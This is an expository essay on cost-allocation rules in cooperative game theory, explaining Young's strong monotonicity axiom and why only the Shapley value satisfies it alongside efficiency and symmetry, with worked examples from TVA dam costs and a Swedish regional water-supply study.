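# Strong monotonicity as a fairness axiom for cost-allocation rules

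## What is a cost-allocation rule?

A cost-allocation rule is a formula for dividing the cost of a shared facility among its users, such as aircraft of different sizes that land on one runway or neighbouring towns that draw water from one pipeline. Economists and game theorists study these rules through axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule should meet. One such axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that if the cost a user adds to each group of users stays the same or falls, that user's charge must not rise. In *Cost Allocation*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1985) states his theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, recovers the exact cost and treats interchangeable users alike.

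According to Young, dividing the cost is hard because the charges must add up to the cost, with no profit or deficit, and there is no objective basis for tracing it to particular users. Dams are the classic example. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, the 1933 Act that founded the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency, required it to determine how much of the cost of its Muscle Shoals and Norris Dam projects to charge to flood control, navigation, hydroelectric power and two other purposes. The same concrete wall holds back floods, deepens the channel for barges and feeds the turbines, so no one can identify which part of it serves only the barges.

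### The cost game

Let N be the set of all users and n their number. Game theorists describe the problem with a cost game, a function c that gives, for every group S of users, the least cost c(S) of serving only that group, with c(∅) = 0. A user, or "player" in game theory, is any party that may have to pay. Users need not be people. In the TVA's case they are purposes, and "navigation pays" means that part of the cost is assigned to navigation in the accounts.

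Young gives the following cost game, which he takes from a 1942 study of the TVA by J. S. Ransmeier.

| Group served | Least cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163,520 |
| Flood control | 140,826 |
| Power | 250,096 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301,607 |
| Navigation and power | 378,821 |
| Flood control and power | 367,370 |
| All three | 412,584 |

Three separate projects would cost 554,442, so building jointly saves 141,858. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980) point out in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* that the ways of serving two groups together include serving each one alone. The least cost of serving them together is therefore never more than the least cost of serving them apart.

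Someone must choose the users before writing down the costs, and the choice can matter. Young imagines a mathematician who flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago on a single fare of $540. If she gives one lecture in each city, the three sponsors are the natural users. If she gives three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago, the users might be the three sponsors or the six lectures, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine which. The number of users also determines how much data is needed. Three users require seven cost figures, while the 18 Swedish municipalities that Young and colleagues studied would have required 262,143, so they merged the municipalities into six units.

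### Marginal cost

The marginal cost of user i to a group S that does not contain i is c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S), the extra cost of including i. Each TVA purpose has four marginal costs, one for each group it could join.

| User | Joining nobody | Joining one other user | Joining both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163,520 | 160,781 (flood control); 128,725 (power) | 45,214 |
| Flood control | 140,826 | 138,087 (navigation); 117,274 (power) | 33,763 |
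| Power | 250,096 | 215,301 (navigation); 226,544 (flood control) | 110,977 |

If each purpose pays only what it adds to the cost of the other two (the last column), the TVA collects 189,954, less than half of the total cost. If each pays what it would cost alone, the TVA collects 141,858 too much. A rule has to collect exactly the total cost, and it has to do so for any cost game. Formally, a cost-allocation rule is a function that takes any cost game c and returns a list of charges x₁, …, xₙ, one for each user.

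Nearly every writer on the subject imposes two conditions. Efficiency requires the charges to add up to the total cost c(N), though Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, notes that this implies efficiency in the economist's sense only where cooperation by everyone is the best arrangement. Symmetry requires two users to pay the same if they add the same cost to every group containing neither of them: if c(S ∪ {i}) = c(S ∪ {j}) for every such group S, then xᵢ = xⱼ.

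Symmetry rests on a bigger assumption, which Young calls very significant, that the cost function contains all the data that bear on the problem. A rule of this kind cannot use population, water use or ability to pay unless they affect the costs. Dividing costs directly by population can charge a group more than it would pay on its own, because it ignores differences such as who already has a lake nearby. Young and colleagues found that dividing the Swedish water costs this way would have charged the group of municipalities around Malmö 34.22 million crowns, when it could have supplied itself for 20.81 million.

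### The Shapley value

The central rule in this subject is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Young explains it by imagining that users join the project one at a time, each paying the marginal cost of joining those already there. Users who join early usually pay more, so the charge depends on the order. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each user's charge over all possible orders (six for three users), with equal weight on each.

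| Order of joining | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, flood control, power | 163,520 | 138,087 | 110,977 |
| Navigation, power, flood control | 163,520 | 33,763 | 215,301 |
| Flood control, navigation, power | 160,781 | 140,826 | 110,977 |
| Flood control, power, navigation | 45,214 | 140,826 | 226,544 |
| Power, navigation, flood control | 128,725 | 33,763 | 250,096 |
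| Power, flood control, navigation | 45,214 | 117,274 | 250,096 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 117,829 | 100,756.5 | 193,998.5 |

Every row adds up to 412,584, so the averages do too, and efficiency comes for free.

Listing orders soon becomes tedious, because n users can join in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 of them. Many orders give a user the same marginal cost, however, since all that counts is who has already joined and not the sequence in which they did so. If a group S has |S| members, then |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! orders put exactly that group ahead of user i. Collecting these gives the Shapley formula:

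xᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, including the empty one. With three users the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each single user and 1/3 for joining both others. Navigation's charge is therefore (163,520 + 45,214)/3 + (160,781 + 128,725)/6 = 69,578 + 48,251 = 117,829, as in the table.

Users don't really sign up in a random order, and Shapley justified the formula in a different way. In *A value for n-person games* (republished online in 2009), he wrote down general requirements for a solution and deduced the formula from them. Modern accounts use four requirements: efficiency, symmetry, the dummy requirement and additivity. A dummy user adds no cost to any group, so c(S ∪ {i}) = c(S) for every S, and must pay nothing. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*,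 define the term more widely, to cover anyone who adds exactly their own stand-alone cost to every group, and require that user to pay that cost. Additivity requires that if c and c′ are two cost games with the same users, each user's charge for the combined game c + c′ equals the sum of their charges for c and c′.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy condition and additivity. His paper lists three axioms because it combines efficiency and the dummy condition into one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives the combined axiom. In terms of costs, if the cost of every group depends only on which members of some set T it includes, then the members of T must together pay c(T). If T is everybody, this is efficiency. If T is everybody except a dummy user, the others must pay the whole cost, so the dummy user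 pays nothing.

Additivity is the axiom that people dispute. Young's accounting reason for it is that a firm with separate books for construction, maintenance and interest would like to allocate each category separately and reach the same total however it draws the categories. Serrano ranks additivity lowest of the four axioms in ethical content and regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. He seems right that convenience for the bookkeeper is a weak reason to call a charge fair. Strong monotonicity is interesting largely because it yields the same rule without assuming additivity.

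### The rival rules

The core is the set of allocations of the total cost under which no group S pays more than c(S), the cost of serving that group alone. Several rules are designed to choose an allocation in the core. In the core of the TVA game, flood control and power together pay at most 367,370, so navigation pays at least 45,214. The core contains many allocations in this game, but it can be empty in others.

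The nucleolus is the single allocation that makes the smallest saving of any group as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The saving of a group S is c(S) minus what its members pay. For the TVA, the tightest constraints come from the three purposes taken singly, and the nucleolus gives each a saving of 47,286. The per capita nucleolus, which Young credits to Grotte (1970), follows the same procedure after dividing each group's saving by its number of members, so a pair must save twice as much as a single user to count as equally well off.

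Engineers have their own method, called separable costs remaining benefits (SCRB). Each user first pays the cost they add to the full group. The rule then splits the rest in proportion to each user's remaining benefit, which is their stand-alone cost minus what they have already paid. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the western United States, adopted SCRB in 1954 and used it for the final allocation of the costs of California's Central Valley Project, according to its *Central Valley Project Final Cost Allocation Study Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). In the agency's version, described on its *Past Discussions* page, the benefit to a purpose replaces its stand-alone cost when the benefit is smaller.

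Equal division needs the least information. It charges everyone c(N)/n, whatever the other entries in the cost game may be.

The table shows the charges under all five rules for the TVA data. All except the Shapley value charges are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. The SCRB charges use stand-alone cost as the measure of benefit.

| Rule | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
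| Shapley value | 117,829 | 100,756.5 | 193,998.5 |
| Nucleolus | 116,234 | 93,540 | 202,810 |
| Per capita nucleolus | 120,841 | 105,138 | 186,604 |
| SCRB | 117,476 | 99,157 | 195,951 |
| Equal division | 137,528 | 137,528 | 137,528 |

### Judging a rule

All five allocations lie in the core, so an arbitrator with only this table could defend any of them. The four rules other than equal division differ by at most about 16,200 on any charge. Even under equal division, each purpose pays less than it would alone, though flood control saves only 3,298.

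The rules differ in how they respond to a change in the cost game. Suppose that pleasure boating joins the scheme as a fourth user and adds no cost to any group. Equal division now charges each of the four users 103,146, so the boaters pay a quarter of the cost of a dam that would have been the same without them. Under the Shapley value, the boaters pay nothing and the other three charges do not change. Equal division therefore violates the dummy condition, but the original data could not show this because they contain no dummy user. The nucleolus has a different fault. Tijs and Driessen list it as efficient, independent of the users' names and satisfying the dummy condition, so by Shapley's theorem it cannot be additive.

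The axiomatic method judges a rule by properties that hold in every cost game, not by whether one set of charges looks right. Tijs and Driessen compare choosing a rule to choosing a suitable statistical test. Theorists can establish which properties each rule has, but no rule has all the desirable ones, so the people involved or their arbitrator must decide which matter most in their case.

Some of these properties, such as efficiency, symmetry and membership of the core, can be checked from the charges in a single cost game. Others compare the charges in two games, typically before and after some cost has changed. These comparisons matter to users who choose a rule before they know the costs, as the builders of dams generally do. Under SCRB or the nucleolus, for example, a cost overrun can lower a user's charge. Strong monotonicity also compares two games, and it applies to one user at a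 time.

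## What does strong monotonicity require?

Under strong monotonicity, a user's charge can rise between two cost games with the same users only if at least one of that user's marginal costs rises. Write xᵢ(c) for the charge that a rule gives user i in the game c. The rule is strongly monotonic if, for every user i and every pair of games c and c′,

c′(S ∪ {i}) − c′(S) ≤ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) for every group S that does not contain i

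implies xᵢ(c′) ≤ xᵢ(c).

Navigation has four marginal costs in the TVA game, and if all four fall or stay the same, the axiom requires that navigation's charge not rise. If three fall and one rises, the axiom does not apply. Since either game can be treated as the old one, the axiom also requires that a user's charge not fall if none of the user's marginal costs falls. The condition does not involve the total cost or other users' marginal costs.

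Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, introduced the axiom for players who share a gain. It requires that a player not receive less if their marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same. In his 1985 book, Young restated the axiom for costs and described a strongly monotonic rule as one that "does not create perverse incentives".

### Weaker conditions

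Young's strong monotonicity strengthens a condition that Nimrod Megiddo formulated in 1974, now usually called aggregate monotonicity. Aggregate monotonicity requires that nobody pay less when the total cost c(N) rises and the cost of every smaller group stays the same. Young compares it to the principle that no state should lose a seat in a legislature because the legislature has grown.

According to Young and colleagues, a cost-allocation rule for water projects need only specify how to divide different totals while the costs of smaller groups stay fixed, because users abandon their alternatives once they agree on a joint project. Suppose the dam for all three TVA purposes costs 415,584 instead of 412,584, and the costs for single purposes and pairs stay the same. Aggregate monotonicity then requires that no purpose's charge fall. The Shapley value raises each charge by 1,000.

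Coalitional monotonicity extends this to every group. If the cost of one group T rises and no other group's cost changes, no member of T may pay less. Suppose that a dam for navigation and flood control alone would cost 303,407 instead of 301,607. Neither purpose may then pay less. Under the Shapley value each pays 300 more and power pays 600 less, even though the dam for all three costs the same as before. This is because a dam without power now costs more, so including power saves more. In 1962 the economist Martin Shubik regarded this condition as essential for preventing "corporate idiocy" when firms allocate costs, according to Basteck and Huettner's *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023).

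Strong monotonicity implies coalitional monotonicity. Suppose that only c(T) rises and that user i belongs to T. Then i's marginal cost c(T) − c(T without i) rises and i's other marginal costs stay the same, so a strongly monotonic rule cannot lower i's charge. Coalitional monotonicity in turn implies aggregate monotonicity, which is the special case where T is the whole set N.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Young notes that the per capita nucleolus satisfies aggregate monotonicity, but it cannot satisfy coalitional monotonicity with five or more users, because it always chooses from the core when the core is not empty. Equal division satisfies coalitional monotonicity, since every user's charge rises and falls with c(N), but it is not strongly monotonic. Suppose that towns A and B share a water plant, and A repairs its leaking pipes while B doubles in size. If A now adds less to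 the cost of the plant but the total cost rises, equal division still charges A more.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving A alone | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of serving B alone | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of serving both | 16 | 24 |
| A's marginal cost of joining nobody | 10 | 8 |
| A's marginal cost of joining B | 6 | 4 |
| A's charge under equal division | 8 | 12 |
| A's charge under the Shapley value | 8 | 6 |

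Both of A's marginal costs have fallen by 2, yet equal division raises A's charge by 50%, to more than A would pay to supply itself. Coalitional monotonicity allows this because A belongs to the group {A, B}, whose cost has risen. Strong monotonicity rules it out because it separates A's contribution to that rise from B's.

These two conditions are easy to confuse. *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs* (2014) states strong monotonicity correctly in symbols but explains it in words as the requirement that if a group's total cost falls, none of its members should pay more. Equal division satisfies the verbal version whenever only one group's cost changes, but it fails the symbolic one.

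A much weaker requirement is what Basteck and Huettner call weak coalitional monotonicity, which they credit to Zhou (1991). If only the cost of group T rises, the members of T must not pay less in total, though some individual members may. Basteck and Huettner report that nearly every rule in the literature satisfies it, including the nucleolus, which violates even aggregate monotonicity. So the rules differ mostly in how a change in a group's cost affects its individual members.

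### Marginality

If a user's marginal costs are the same in two games, c and c′, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so the user's charge must also be the same in both. This consequence, called marginality, makes a user's charge depend only on that user's marginal costs. Basteck and Huettner quote Young's remark that marginality is an independence condition rather than a monotonicity condition.

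Suppose that in the TVA example barges need a bigger lock, which adds 6,000 to the cost of every scheme that serves navigation. Flood control's marginal costs, c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) with i as flood control, do not change, because both terms rise by 6,000 when S includes navigation and neither rises when it does not. Power's marginal costs do not change either. By marginality, both purposes pay what they paid before, so by efficiency navigation pays the whole 6,000. Equal division would charge 2,000 of it to each purpose, so it violates marginality as well.

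This settles a practical problem that Young and colleagues met in Sweden. Some towns had to pump water up to a local reservoir before distributing it, and it was unclear whether to include the cost of those pumps in the cost game or charge it to the town separately. The study recommends a rule under which this choice doesn't change what any town pays in total. Any efficient rule that satisfies marginality does this if the town would need the same pumps whichever group it joined, for the same reason that navigation pays for its own lock.

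Young points out in the 1982 working paper that Shapley's original axioms imply marginality. If a user has the same marginal costs in c and c′, that user is a dummy in the difference game c − c′ and pays nothing there. Additivity then makes the user's charges in c and c′ equal. Marginality alone is a much weaker assumption than the dummy and additivity axioms together.

Marginality is also weaker than strong monotonicity, since it allows a user's charge to fall when that user's marginal costs rise. For example, suppose a rule for two users charges user 1 the amount 2c({1}) − [c({1, 2}) − c({2})] and charges user 2 the rest of c({1, 2}). Each charge depends only on that user's own marginal costs, but user 1 pays less when joining user 2 becomes more expensive. This rule is efficient, but it treats the two users differently. Among rules that are both efficient and symmetric, marginality and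 strong monotonicity are equivalent, because only the Shapley value satisfies marginality and it is also strongly monotonic.

### Why the Shapley value satisfies the axiom

Write w(S) for the weight that the Shapley formula gives to user i's marginal cost of joining group S. These weights depend only on the sizes of the groups, so they are the same in every game with n users. The change in i's charge from c to c′ is therefore

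xᵢ(c′) − xᵢ(c) = Σ w(S) × [change in i's marginal cost to S].

Every weight is positive, so if no marginal cost rises, every term in the sum is zero or negative and the charge cannot rise. The Shapley value satisfies a slightly stronger condition than the axiom, because the charge must fall if any marginal cost falls and none rises. The weights also add up to one, so the change in the charge lies between the smallest and largest changes in the user's marginal costs. Town A's marginal costs both fell by 2, so its charge also fell by 2.

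Many other rules satisfy strong monotonicity if nothing else is required of them. Two examples are charging each user their stand-alone cost and charging each user the cost they add to the full group, though neither recovers the exact cost. Another rule fixes one order of joining for all games, say navigation, then flood control, then power, and charges each user the marginal cost in that order. This rule is strongly monotonic and always recovers the exact cost, but it isn't symmetric, since a user may pay more for coming earlier in the list.

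### Costs and savings

Game theorists often describe a joint project by what it saves. The saving of a group S is the sum of its members' stand-alone costs minus the cost of serving them together:

v(S) = Σ c({j}) − c(S), where the sum runs over the members j of S.

User i's marginal saving is then v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = c({i}) − [c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S)], the stand-alone cost minus the marginal cost. In this form, strong monotonicity requires that i's share of the savings, c({i}) − xᵢ, not fall if none of i's marginal savings falls.

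If c({i}) is the same in both games, the two versions are equivalent, because a marginal saving falls exactly when the corresponding marginal cost rises, and i's share of the savings falls exactly when i's charge rises. The versions can differ when the stand-alone cost changes. In the example of the two towns before the repairs, suppose that A's stand-alone cost falls from 10 to 6 and its marginal cost of joining B falls from 6 to 5. Under the cost version, A's charge cannot rise. Under the savings version, A's saving cannot rise, because its marginal saving from joining B has dropped from 4 to 1, so its charge can fall by at most 4. The Shapley value lowers A's charge from 8 to 5.5 and its saving from 2 to 0.5, which satisfies both conditions.

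Sometimes only one version applies. If A's stand-alone cost falls from 10 to 9 while its marginal cost of joining B rises from 5 to 6, the cost version places no limit on A's charge. But A's marginal saving from joining B drops from 5 to 3, so under the savings version A's saving cannot increase.

The Shapley value satisfies both versions because its weights add up to one. Applying the formula to v gives user i the amount c({i}) − xᵢ, which is what that user saves when the formula is applied to c. For other rules, the choice between costs and savings can matter a great deal. Equal division of the TVA's cost charges every purpose the same amount, whereas equal division of its savings leaves power paying more than twice as much as flood control, exactly as under the nucleolus. Young prefers to work with costs because they are usually known, whereas benefits are often conjectural and easy to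 distort.

When some costs are unknown, strong monotonicity can conflict with formulation independence, which a rule satisfies if, roughly, it makes no difference whether the problem is stated in costs or in savings. Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, studied problems in which planners know the figures only for groups of certain sizes, as they might if each figure required its own engineering study. He showed that formulation independence is in general incompatible with margin monotonicity, an adaptation of strong monotonicity to such problems, and argued that formulation independence should come first. The two properties don't conflict when the cost game is complete, since the Shapley value has both.

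### When users join or leave

Population monotonicity is a different condition, despite the similar name. It concerns changes in who takes part while the cost game stays fixed. *Population Monotonic Allocation Schemes for Vertex Cover Games* (Xiao, Fang and Du, 2020) defines it for a scheme that divides the cost of every possible group among its members. When a group grows, none of its existing members may pay more. Computer scientists often call this cross-monotonicity. According to *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023), it is useful when users hold private information because it helps in designing mechanisms that no group of users can manipulate by lying.

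The Shapley value has this property in the TVA game. If the dam served only navigation and flood control, navigation's charge would be (163,520 + 160,781)/2 = 162,150.5. When power joins, that charge falls to 117,829, because each purpose's marginal costs fall as the group it joins gets larger. Such cost games are called submodular, and Xiao and colleagues cite Yves Sprumont's proof that every submodular game has a population monotonic scheme. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) uses the Shapley value as such a scheme in a convex game, the equivalent for sharing gains.

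Strong monotonicity can explain this result if we treat a departure as a change in the cost game. If power stays on the list of users but no longer adds any cost to any group, navigation's marginal cost of joining power rises from 128,725 to 163,520, and its marginal cost of joining the other two users rises from 45,214 to 160,781. Its other two marginal costs do not change, so under strong monotonicity its charge cannot fall. Under the Shapley value, a dummy does not affect anyone else's charge, so navigation pays 162,150.5, the same as if power had left.

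This argument fails when marginal costs can rise with the size of the group. Xiao and colleagues give an example with three users in which serving any one or two of them costs 1 and serving all three costs 2. If nobody paid more when the third user joined, the total charged across the three pairs would be at least twice the cost of serving everyone, because each user belongs to two pairs. But the pairs cost 3 altogether, and twice the full cost is 4. No efficient rule can therefore be population monotonic in this game. The Shapley value, for example, charges each user 1/2 in a pair and 2/3 in the full group. This increase doesn't violate strong monotonicity. If user 3 became a dummy, user 1's marginal cost of joining user 3 would rise from 0 to 1, but the marginal cost of joining both others would fall from 1 to 0, so the axiom would not apply.

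## What goes wrong under rules that are not monotonic?

Young's evidence comes from two water projects, the TVA dam with an imagined cost overrun and a regional water supply in southern Sweden. In both, SCRB lowers a participant's charge when the joint project becomes more expensive and nothing else changes. The nucleolus does the same in the Swedish case.

### The TVA dam under SCRB

Young supposes that the dam for all three purposes costs 515,000 (thousand dollars) instead of 412,584, while the costs of all smaller schemes stay the same. He then adds a further overrun of 3,000, which brings the total to 518,000. The table shows the SCRB calculation for both totals. A purpose's "separable cost" is the amount it adds to the cost of a dam serving the other two.

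| | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost | 163,520 | 140,826 | 250,096 | 554,442 |
| **Total cost 515,000** | | | | |
| Separable cost | 147,630 | 136,179 | 213,393 | 497,202 |
| Remaining benefit | 15,890 | 4,647 | 36,703 | 57,240 |
| Share of the rest | 4,940.8 | 1,444.9 | 11,412.3 | 17,798 |
| Charge | 152,570.8 | 137,623.9 | 224,805.3 | 515,000 |
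| **Total cost 518,000** | | | | |
| Separable cost | 150,630 | 139,179 | 216,393 | 506,202 |
| Remaining benefit | 12,890 | 1,647 | 33,703 | 48,240 |
| Share of the rest | 3,152.5 | 402.8 | 8,242.7 | 11,798 |
| Charge | 153,782.5 | 139,581.8 | 224,635.7 | 518,000 |
| **Change in charge** | +1,211.7 | +1,957.9 | −169.6 | +3,000 |

Young rounds intermediate results and gives the changes as 1,210, 1,957 and −169. With or without this rounding, power is charged less because the dam ran over budget.

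SCRB in effect divides the total saving from the joint project in proportion to remaining benefits. The overrun cuts that saving by 7.6%, from 39,442 to 36,442. It also cuts every purpose's remaining benefit by 3,000, which is almost two thirds of flood control's but only a twelfth of power's. Power's share of the saving therefore grows from 64.1% to 69.9%, enough that power saves more than it did before the overrun.

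This happens only when the project is barely worth doing. At the original total of 412,584, an overrun of 3,000 raises each charge by roughly 1,000, with power paying 975 of the overrun. Power's charge keeps rising with the total until about 515,100. It then falls until the total reaches 519,647, when a separate flood-control project would cost no more than including flood control in the dam. Young therefore had to raise the total by a quarter to find the reversal, which in this example occurs only within a narrow range of totals. The example still shows that SCRB violates aggregate monotonicity, but it is little evidence of how often planners would meet the problem.

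The nucleolus passes the same test. When the total rises from 515,000 to 518,000, it charges navigation and power 750 more each and flood control 1,500 more. It always satisfies aggregate monotonicity when there are three users and joint supply costs no more than three separate projects. Mirás Calvo, Quinteiro Sandomingo and Sánchez-Rodríguez (2021) prove this directly in *Considerations on the aggregate monotonicity of the nucleolus and the core-center*, partly to settle the matter after another paper claimed that three-player counterexamples exist.

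### Water for Skåne

The 18 municipalities that Young and colleagues studied lie in Skåne, the southernmost region of Sweden. They drew their water from local wells and from two pipeline systems fed by the lakes Vombsjön and Ringsjön. Starting from 1970, the researchers estimated the cost of meeting the extra demand that planners then forecast for 1980. Their six merged units are A (around Ängelholm), H (around Helsingborg), K (Kävlinge and Lomma), L (Lund), M (around Malmö) and T (around Trelleborg).

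The researchers needed a cost figure for each of the 63 groups that six units can form. They mapped the possible pipe routes and, for each stretch, chose the pipe diameter that minimised the yearly cost of pipes, pumps and electricity, spreading capital costs over 20 years at 6% interest. They added the cost of treating the water, which they estimated because detailed figures were not available, and then looked for the cheapest combination of sources for each group. Where cooperation saved nothing, they added up the costs of the separate schemes. Units A and K, for example, would cost 32.86 million crowns together, the sum of their separate costs of 21.95 and 10.91 million.

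Supplying all six units jointly costs 83.82 million crowns, compared with 108.61 million if each unit is supplied separately. The table gives each unit's charge under four rules, in millions of crowns. The figure in brackets is the change in that charge if the joint project costs 4 million more and the cost of every smaller scheme stays the same.

| | A | H | K | L | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
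| Cost alone | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 |
| Cost added to the other five | 17.36 | 9.85 | 0.82 | 6.40 | 12.89 | 14.06 |
| SCRB | 19.54 (+1.88) | 13.28 (+0.91) | 5.62 (−0.16) | 10.90 (+0.07) | 16.66 (+0.65) | 17.82 (+0.65) |
| Shapley value | 20.01 (+0.67) | 10.71 (+0.67) | 6.61 (+0.67) | 10.37 (+0.67) | 16.94 (+0.67) | 19.18 (+0.67) |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 (+0.41) | 12.06 (+1.19) | 5.00 (−0.49) | 8.61 (+1.19) | 18.32 (+0.84) | 19.49 (+0.84) |
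| Per capita nucleolus | 20.03 (+0.67) | 12.52 (+0.67) | 3.94 (+0.67) | 9.07 (+0.67) | 18.54 (+0.67) | 19.71 (+0.67) |

Before the overrun, the four rules differ by less than 3 million on any charge. H, K and L could together supply themselves for 27.26 million, but SCRB charges them 29.80 million and the Shapley value 27.69 million. The nucleolus and the per capita nucleolus charge them less than 27.26 million.

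After the overrun, K pays less under both SCRB and the nucleolus. Under SCRB, this happens for the same reason as it did for power in the TVA case. K has the largest remaining benefit, so its share of the shrinking saving grows. Under the nucleolus, K's payment falls for a different reason, which is easiest to follow with an overrun of only 1 million.

The groups with the least to gain from the joint project are A alone, M with T, and the trio of H, K and L. Acting separately, these three groups would spend 88.62 million. The joint project saves them 4.80 million, and the nucleolus gives each group a third of that, so an overrun of 1 million costs each group 0.33 million. How H, K and L divide their 0.33 million depends on the groups with the next least to gain, which include "everyone except H" and "everyone except L". Acting separately would cost these two groups the same as before, so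 they would bear the whole overrun if H and L did not pay more. The nucleolus raises the charges of H and L by 0.22 million each. Their combined increase of 0.44 million exceeds the trio's 0.33 million, so K's charge has to fall by 0.11 million. K's charge does not need to rise to protect "everyone except K", because K pays 5.00 million and adds only 0.82 million to the cost of the others.

With the full overrun of 4 million, the core is empty. Each unit belongs to exactly three of the groups {A, H, L}, {A, K, L, M, T}, {A, H, K, M, T} and {H, K, L, M, T}, and these groups could supply themselves for a total of 261.07 million, which is less than three times 87.82 million. But the empty core does not explain the reversal, since K's charge already falls after the first million of overrun, when every group still saves by taking part.

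The overrun is hypothetical, though it resembles a real one. The Sydvatten Company, an association of several of the municipalities, was building an 80-kilometre tunnel to bring water from Lake Bolmen, outside the region, and by 1982 the costs were already well above the forecast. According to *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a summary for officials published by IIASA, the institute in Austria where the researchers worked, the planners divided the project's costs by population. That rule is crude, but it handles an overrun sensibly because everybody's charge rises by the same percentage.

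### Megiddo's example

Nimrod Megiddo had already found this fault in the nucleolus in 1974, using an example in which nine players share a gain. Britvin and Tarashnina recalculate the example in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*. When the total gain rises from 12 to 13 and no smaller group can gain more than before, player 6's share falls from 2 to 1.89.

The arithmetic is the same as in the Skåne example. The nucleolus gives a third of the extra unit to each of the trios {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, so players 1, 2 and 3 get a ninth each. It must also give an extra third to several pairs, including {1, 4} and {1, 5}, so players 4 and 5 get two ninths each. Together they get more than their trio's third, so player 6 loses a ninth.

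*The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games* (Hokari, 2000) shows that an example needs only four players, not nine, even in convex games, which correspond to submodular cost games. So the problem does not depend on strange cost data.

Not everyone regards such violations as a problem. Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010), in *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, remark that examples are scarce and have no economic interpretation, and they use a four-player game to illustrate a class of economic situations in which aggregate monotonicity is unappealing. The first remark seems too strong, because the Skåne figures come from an engineering study of real pipelines. Their second point could still hold for other kinds of project, but it's hard to see why K should gain from an overrun on a shared water supply.

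### Rules that pass the overrun test

The Shapley value is far from the only rule that avoids these reversals. Equal division does so trivially, and so does division by population. The per capita nucleolus does too, and Young and colleagues, who call it the weak nucleolus, give a short proof. Let e be the smallest saving per member in any group other than N. Every such group S must then satisfy

Σ xᵢ + e|S| ≤ c(S), where the sum runs over the members i of S.

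Let zᵢ = xᵢ + e, so that the condition becomes Σ zᵢ ≤ c(S), in which the total cost c(N) no longer appears. The charges add up to c(N), so the sum of all the zᵢ is c(N) + ne, and maximizing e means maximizing this sum. The best values of z therefore stay the same when c(N) rises by d, while e falls by d/n, so every charge xᵢ = zᵢ − e rises by d/n. The same argument covers the later rounds that break ties. When six units share an increase of 4 million crowns, each pays 0.67 million more, as under the Shapley value.

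Under this equal split, K, with 26,800 inhabitants, would pay the same share of the overrun as the Malmö group, with 287,300. In an earlier version of the study, Young and colleagues called it unacceptable that a tiny participant might pay as much as its giant neighbours. They preferred the proportional nucleolus, which measures each group's saving relative to what that group could save by itself. Under this rule, the overrun reduces every unit's saving by the same 16%, so K would pay 1.20 million of the 4 million and A only 0.25 million.

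The objection applies to the Shapley value as much as to the per capita nucleolus, but it is weaker than it looks because only c(N) rises in the test, which means the overrun would disappear if any one unit, however small, dropped out. That could be true of a tunnel worth building only if all six take part. But an overrun on a pumping station that only Malmö uses would be like the bigger lock for barges, and the Shapley value would charge it all to M.

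*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* left open whether a rule could combine aggregate monotonicity with other desirable properties. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that a rule can satisfy aggregate monotonicity, symmetry and the dummy condition while always choosing from the core when the core is not empty and charging nobody more than their stand-alone cost. So anyone who only wants to prevent a cost overrun from lowering someone's charge does not need the Shapley value.

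A case for the strong form has to involve other changes in cost. The original TVA data provide one. Suppose a better design takes 3,000 off the cost of any scheme that serves both navigation and flood control, with or without power. The total cost falls to 409,584, and all four of power's marginal costs stay the same.

| Change in charge | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −1,500 | −1,500 | 0 |
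| Equal division | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Per capita nucleolus | −2,500 | −1,000 | +500 |

Under the per capita nucleolus, power pays 500 more for a cheaper dam, although it adds as much to the cost of every group as before. Strong monotonicity forbids this. Aggregate monotonicity does not, because the cost of a pair has changed as well as the total, and coalitional monotonicity does not either, because power does not belong to that pair. A supporter of the per capita nucleolus can reply that navigation and flood control now have a cheaper alternative to the joint dam, so it is fair to give them better terms. The TVA and Skåne overruns give no reason to reject that reply.

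## Why is the Shapley value the only rule left?

Equal division and the per capita nucleolus both handle a cost overrun sensibly, but each can violate strong monotonicity when other costs change. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only cost-allocation rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

The "if" half needs no new argument, since the Shapley value has all three properties. The "only if" half is more surprising, because none of these properties involves averages or orders of joining.

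The theorem can be shortened to "the Shapley value is the unique strongly monotonic method" only if "method" already implies efficiency and symmetry. In his 1985 book, Young requires a cost allocation method to recover the exact cost, which means it must be efficient. Without such assumptions the short version is false, because charging every user their stand-alone cost is also strongly monotonic.

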